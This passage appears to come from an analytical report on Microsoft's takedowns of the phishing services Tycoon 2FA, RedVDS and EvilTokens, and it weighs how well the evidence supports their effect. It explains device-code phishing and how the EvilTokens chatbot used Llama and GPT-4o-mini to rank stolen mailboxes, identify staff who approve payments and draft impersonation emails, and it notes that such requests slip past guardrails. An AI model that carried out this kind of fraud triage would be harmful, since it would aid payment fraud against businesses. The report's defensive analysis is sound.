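Hogan-Burney's post of 1 May 2026, Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* (2026), is about a different danger, advanced models that find flaws in software. She cited the announcement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a sign that cybersecurity had reached a turning point. She wanted developers to test such models before release and give trusted defenders access first. She also wanted organisations to concentrate on flaws that attackers can exploit in practice, and governments to support the volunteers who maintain open-source software, because a flood of AI-discovered flaws could overwhelm them. She did not mention the DCU, its lawsuits or fraud.

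The criminals in the DCU's cases mostly did not need software flaws. In its technical post on StealC, Microsoft wrote that the people who spread such malware rely on "ordinary user behavior rather than software vulnerabilities", such as getting someone to download a fake program or paste in a command. Faster patching would not have protected H2-Pharma from an email with false payment instructions. Suing a phishing service, in turn, would not protect a hospital running flawed software. Hogan-Burney came closest to the unit's work when she urged companies that deploy advanced models to watch for misuse, and governments to encourage cooperation in shutting out known attackers. Those measures would apply to a group like Storm-2139 but would do little about the sellers of virtual computers and certificates that Masada was pursuing that spring.

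### Whether the takedowns last

In his Tycoon 2FA post, Masada argued that "sustained pressure" stops any one criminal service from staying dominant and steadily raises the cost and risk of crime. The unit had been suing more often. Masada counted 31 lawsuits in spring 2025, and Microsoft counted 35 by January 2026 and around 40 by June. Some sellers had also become more careful. Tycoon 2FA's operator, for example, refused to sell to the DCU's investigators without a trusted intermediary.

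The best evidence for his argument is a fall in phishing linked to Tycoon 2FA. In its review of the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft reported a 92 per cent drop, from a monthly average of 15.1 million messages in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June. But CrowdStrike had reported that activity fell to a quarter of its usual level on 4 and 5 March, then returned to that level. SC Media's *Takedown fails to deter Tycoon2FA phishing kit revival* dates that finding to March.

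The two reports conflict less than they seem to. CrowdStrike's data covers only the first weeks, and Microsoft's figures show a fall of just 15 per cent in March. The steepest drop, 74 per cent, came in May. Microsoft also counted phishing messages, whereas CrowdStrike counted the break-ins to cloud accounts that its response team handled. Most phishing emails fail, so criminals who choose their targets better could send far fewer and still break into as many accounts. CrowdStrike's count measures harm more directly, but Microsoft's longer record is better evidence of whether the takedown lasted.

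Microsoft's choice of baseline exaggerates the effect of the seizure. Its monthly percentages imply that volume had already fallen to about 8.7 million messages in February, before the seizure, some 42 per cent below the late-2025 average. From February to June, volume fell by about 86 per cent. That is still a very large drop, but Microsoft was wrong to describe the full 92 per cent as a decline "since the disruption operation began". CrowdStrike also overstated part of its case. It treated newly observed internet addresses as a sign that the operators had bought replacements after the takedown, but five of the seven March addresses it lists appeared on 1 or 2 March, before the announcement.

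Microsoft seized 330 domains, which were only part of the network. On the same day, the security nonprofit Shadowserver sent national response teams 25,206 records of domains that its partners associated with the service, according to its *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption*. Many were probably inactive, since the records go back to 2023, but CrowdStrike found phishing pages on domains that had been active since 2025. The operators also lost the protection of Cloudflare, an internet company whose services had made their pages harder to scan and remove. From late March they moved towards Russian .ru domains. The loss of Cloudflare may help explain why the largest fall came two months after the seizure, but Microsoft has not established the cause.

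It is harder to tell whether phishing fell overall. Microsoft reported that no single service had replaced Tycoon 2FA at a comparable scale, and that its count of all email phishing fell from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June. Tycoon 2FA accounted for under 5 million messages of that drop, or less than 2 per cent. Microsoft had earlier said that the service accounted for about 62 per cent of the phishing attempts it blocked in mid-2025, including more than 30 million emails in one month. Thirty million is little more than 1 per cent of 2.4 billion, so the two totals must count different things, but Microsoft does not explain the difference. Malicious calls over Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service, rose to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level, although no evidence links the callers to Tycoon 2FA's former customers.

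There is less evidence about the effect of the RedVDS takedown. Microsoft wrote on 4 March, seven weeks afterwards, that the service had lost more than 95 per cent of its infrastructure. It did not say how it had measured this or whether fraud losses had fallen. Even if the figure is accurate, RedVDS's customers may have rented computers elsewhere.

Masada acknowledged that attackers who lose one tool often shift to "alternatives like Tycoon 2FA". CrowdStrike describes RaccoonO365 as Tycoon 2FA's main competitor, and CyberScoop puts Tycoon 2FA's peak in November 2025, two months after the DCU seized RaccoonO365's websites. The timing is consistent with such a shift, but Microsoft estimated that RaccoonO365 had sold only 100 to 200 subscriptions, perhaps an underestimate, so its customers probably account for little of Tycoon 2FA's growth. Masada presented this switching as evidence that pressure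 works, which makes his claim difficult to test because it would be supported whether criminals quit or moved to a competitor.

Results in older cases were mixed. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Masada recalled that infections involving pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool popular with hackers, had fallen by almost 90 per cent about two years after the unit's 2023 lawsuit. The DCU had sent automated takedown notices throughout that period. It seized about 2,300 domains belonging to the password-stealing malware Lumma in May 2025, but a year later Microsoft named Lumma among the programs that a Fox Tempest customer had spread in recent attacks. CrowdStrike argues that takedowns are less effective when police cannot also make arrests or seize physical assets. RaccoonO365 would be a useful comparison because arrests followed within three months, but Microsoft's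 announcements do not include monthly figures for it like those for Tycoon 2FA.

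## EvilTokens and the cases of autumn 2026

Police moved faster in the DCU's next AI case, against EvilTokens, a phishing service whose customers could ask a chatbot how best to exploit a stolen mailbox. In September 2026, officers in London arrested two men within days of an American court order against the service. Masada announced the case on 22 September in a post titled *Disrupting EvilTokens: The AI Chatbot Built for Cybercrime*, which Microsoft's *The Digital Crimes Unit* lists under his name. He put AI in the title, whereas in the previous year's fraud cases he had treated it as one component among several.

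### From a sign-in code to a stolen inbox

Microsoft dates the launch of EvilTokens to February 2026. The operators sold it on the messaging app Telegram for $1,500 up front and $500 a month. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) describes video tutorials, a store run by a bot, and a referral scheme that paid in cryptocurrency. Six months of EvilTokens cost about $4,500, more than twice as much as six months of Tycoon 2FA, but it still sold well enough for Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) to rank it among the top phishing services.

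The service exploited device code sign-in, which Microsoft offers for devices without a proper keyboard, such as smart TVs, printers and conference-room hardware. The device shows a short code, and its owner types it into a browser on a phone or computer to approve the sign-in. Because the approval happens on a separate device, nothing ties the person who enters the code to the person who requested it.

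Victims received an email about a subject such as an invoice, a shared file or an expiring password, and followed a link to a page displaying a code that the criminals' software had requested from Microsoft. The page then sent them to Microsoft's real sign-in site, where entering the code gave the criminals access to their accounts. According to an earlier Microsoft analysis of these attacks, such codes expire after 15 minutes, so attackers generated a new one when the victim clicked the link.

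EvilTokens' victims approved the sign-in on a genuine Microsoft page, so checking the web address would not have helped them, though it might have exposed Tycoon 2FA's fake login page. They never gave away their passwords, and changing a password afterwards did not necessarily lock the criminal out. Experts cited in *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* (Kapko, 2026) advised people to treat any sign-in code they had not asked for as a warning.

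Once inside, criminals could use EvilTokens to map the organisation's structure and permissions, then use its chatbot to summarise and translate emails, find conversations about money and work out who did what in the company. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, quotes Masada's description of the chatbot's preset prompts, which were for finding discussions of wire transfers, identifying the organisation's "money movers", locating suppliers' invoices and picking the best people to impersonate. The chatbot could then draft a message in the name of someone the victim trusted.

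According to Microsoft, criminals used to need days or weeks to go through a mailbox this way, but EvilTokens largely automated the work and cut the time to minutes. On Microsoft's threat intelligence podcast in May 2026, Jamie Levy of the security company Huntress had described an automated process that went from a captured login to a drafted wire-fraud email within minutes.

### What the AI decided

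Masada wrote that AI helped attackers "write more convincing messages" and also "helped them decide who to target, who to impersonate", and how to get the most money out of the relationship.

He had made much the same claim about RedVDS's customers in January, but those customers had to supply their own AI tools. EvilTokens' operators built the AI into the product and wrote the questions in advance, so a buyer with no experience of payment fraud did not have to know what to look for.

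The chatbot worked on mailboxes that criminals had already broken into, so the "targets" it helped them choose were mainly second victims, such as the colleague or customer who would receive a false payment request. "Target" can also mean a stolen mailbox worth exploiting. Microsoft found in its earlier analysis that attackers had compromised many accounts but followed up on only a small set of valuable ones, chosen partly through automated analysis of public profiles. This does not mean that AI chose who received the first phishing email.

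Outside researchers support the claim about choosing among mailboxes. Cisco's security research group, Talos, cites work by the security firm Sekoia on how EvilTokens processed stolen mail. Meta's Llama models scored each mailbox for financial exposure, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translated the emails. The system then produced three tailored fraud scenarios for each mailbox. Abnormal AI's *EvilTokens* describes a similar arrangement, in which Llama extracted account numbers, wire amounts and payment deadlines, and an OpenAI service translated the emails.

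Those details partly fill a gap in Microsoft's account. A Microsoft spokesperson told Greig that EvilTokens "drew on capabilities from multiple AI models" and called OpenAI an important partner in the disruption, but declined to name the other AI platforms. Llama is probably among them. The choice of models matters because it affects how providers can stop the operators. OpenAI can close an account that it catches processing stolen mail. Meta lets people download Llama and run it themselves, so operators cut off by one hosting company could move to another or use their own machines.

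Neither model was close to the state of the art in 2026. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. The operators did not need anything better, because most of their requests were for office work, such as summarising a long email thread or finding unpaid invoices. An accountant might ask for the same things, so a model's guardrails are unlikely to block them. A request to name the best person to impersonate is more suspicious, but a criminal could get much the same answer by asking who approves payments. Storm-2139's customers, by contrast, needed a way past the filters because they wanted prohibited images.

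The DCU describes EvilTokens as the first "end-to-end AI-enabled cybercrime service" it has disrupted. That is a fair description, since the product could take a customer from the first phishing email to a draft of the fraudulent payment request. Masada went further when he wrote that EvilTokens "used AI at every step of the attack chain". But everything else depended on getting the victim to approve a stranger's sign-in, and that step used an ordinary feature of Microsoft's login system and some conventional automation, which would have worked without AI.

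The evidence is mixed on how much AI personalised the phishing emails. Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* reports that no two lures were identical across 344 victim organisations in one wave of attacks, and presents this as AI personalisation. But Cisco Talos recovered two nearly identical messages that an attacker using ARToken, an EvilTokens affiliate's control panel, had sent about four minutes apart on 20 April. Both findings can be correct, since changing a name and an invoice number is enough to make two emails different. EvilTokens also came with 44 email themes and dozens of templates, so some of the variety that Huntress saw may have come from filling in templates.

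### The court order and the arrests

Microsoft sued in a US federal court together with Health-ISAC, a nonprofit through which healthcare organisations share information about security threats. Acting on an order of 15 September, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites that the service used for its operations and disabled other domains that supported it. Greig puts the number of these supporting domains at 150, but Kapko and Roberts (2026), in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind ‘EvilTokens’*, both put it at more than 175, which is the better-supported figure. In the RedVDS seizure in January, Microsoft had taken only two domains, which hosted the marketplace and the customer portal.

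Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, spent months with Microsoft working out who was behind the service, and traced customers' payments to wallets on the Tron blockchain. *See No EvilTokens* (Daniel, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that SpyCloud, a company that collects stolen login data, contributed records on more than 8,700 compromised accounts. Cloudflare, Shadowserver and the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs helped take the service down. The press coverage is less clear about OpenAI's part, though a company whose models processed the stolen mail could have held useful evidence about the people who submitted it.

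London's Metropolitan Police received Microsoft's information about the administrators in August. On 18 September, officers searched two locations in the London area, seized digital devices and arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, on suspicion of making articles for use in fraud and of money laundering. Roberts dates the arrests to 11 September, but Kapko gives the 18th, and Greig, writing on Tuesday the 22nd, places the searches on the previous Friday. If Microsoft took the websites offline on the 15th, the suspects had up to three days' warning before the police arrived.

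The police released both men on bail while they continued to investigate. An arrest on suspicion does not prove that the men were the "two primary operators" Microsoft said it had identified, or "crooks", as the Fortune headline called them. Neither Microsoft nor the police named them, whereas Microsoft had named four people in the Storm-2139 case. British police do not normally name suspects before charging them, and publicity could damage a later trial, so Microsoft had good reason not to name them.

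Microsoft also announced the case before the court had unsealed it. According to Kapko, the sealed filings refer to five more unidentified people, whom Microsoft accuses of supporting or using the service. In earlier cases, reporters could usually compare the DCU's blog post with a complaint the same day. On 22 September they had only Microsoft's summary. That is a reason for caution about its broadest statements on AI, since Microsoft had made its claims about Storm-2139 more confidently in its post than in its complaint.

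### Twelve thousand inboxes and thirteen complaints

Microsoft linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes in more than 10,000 organisations, mostly in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, India and France. It estimated that about 1,000 criminals used the service. That is an average of roughly twelve inboxes per customer over seven months, and little more than one per organisation. One well-placed mailbox can be enough for payment fraud, and although the service let criminals spread from one account to others in the same company, most apparently did not, or were not detected doing so.

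Much less is known about how much money victims lost. Microsoft matched 13 complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center with activity on EvilTokens. The losses in those complaints came to about $1.7 million, an average of some $130,000 each. Microsoft said it could not estimate total losses and considered the $1.7 million figure conservative.

It is almost certainly too low. Thirteen complaints amount to one for every 900 or so inboxes, and victims outside the United States have less reason to report a fraud to the FBI. If one inbox in a hundred had led to a loss of the same average size, the total would be nearly $16 million. No published evidence supports that rate, and people who lose large sums may be more likely to complain, so 13 complaints are a poor basis for estimating total losses.

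The operators' income is a rough check on the $1.7 million figure. Coinbase traced about $1.1 million in payments to them up to June 2026, in more than 1,000 deposits from more than 700 addresses. If customers had stolen only $1.7 million, they would have paid the operators nearly two-thirds of it, a poor return for the risk. So either the real losses were much larger or many customers made little or nothing.

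Many buyers may have paid once, failed to make money and left. The payments average less than $1,600 per address, which is about the joining fee. But the number of addresses may differ from the number of customers, and Coinbase may not have found every wallet.

It is also unclear whether all of the $1.1 million came from EvilTokens. Roberts reports that Coinbase's total starts in October 2025, four months before Microsoft says EvilTokens launched. Charlotte Surrey, a Coinbase investigator, told Roberts that the kit cost between $100 and $300 a month, while Cisco Talos gives the same prices as Microsoft, $1,500 and $500. The operators may have sold an earlier, cheaper product before February. If so, part of the traced revenue did not come from the service Masada described.

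In January, Microsoft linked RedVDS, which had no AI of its own, to about $40 million in reported American losses. One RedVDS victim, H2-Pharma, lost more than four times as much as all 13 EvilTokens complainants together. The DCU's strongest claim about AI therefore rests on a case with a fairly small documented loss. The comparison does not show that a chatbot makes fraud less profitable, because RedVDS operated for longer and its customers used it for many kinds of fraud.

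Huntress found that device code phishing, the technique EvilTokens uses, increased by 1,380 per cent, or almost fifteenfold, between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. The timing fits the launch of EvilTokens, which probably helped to popularise the technique. But the figure covers all device code phishing and starts from what may have been a low base. It also does not separate the effect of the AI from that of a sign-in method that many people had never been warned about. A better test of Masada's claim would compare the money lost per mailbox stolen using EvilTokens with the loss from a similar kit without a chatbot, but 13 complaints are too few for that.

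### After the seizure

Masada made more modest claims about this takedown than Microsoft had about its action against Storm-2139. He said that EvilTokens' infrastructure was gone "but the model it demonstrated will not disappear with it". Rich Mozeleski, who appeared with Levy on Microsoft's podcast in May, had also predicted more such services.

There are good reasons to agree with them. Investigators found that the operators had largely "vibe coded" the platform, meaning that AI models wrote most of the software. A competitor could do the same, and could rent or download similar models to read stolen mail. According to Coinbase, the operators were already looking beyond Microsoft's customers and working on tools to attack Gmail accounts and accounts protected by Okta, which manages logins for other businesses.

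The arrests are the main reason to hope for a more lasting effect than seizures alone have had. CrowdStrike had seen the lack of arrests in the Tycoon 2FA case as a weakness. The devices police seized may also help identify customers, some of whom Microsoft and its partners had already reported to law enforcement. Most of the roughly 1,000 EvilTokens users were presumably still free to look for another supplier.

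Masada's next post, *Disrupting the service economy behind transnational cybercrime operations*, appeared on 14 October. Its title does not mention AI and returns to the idea behind his November 2024 post on ONNX, *Targeting the cybercrime supply chain*, that the DCU does the most damage by going after the businesses that supply other criminals.
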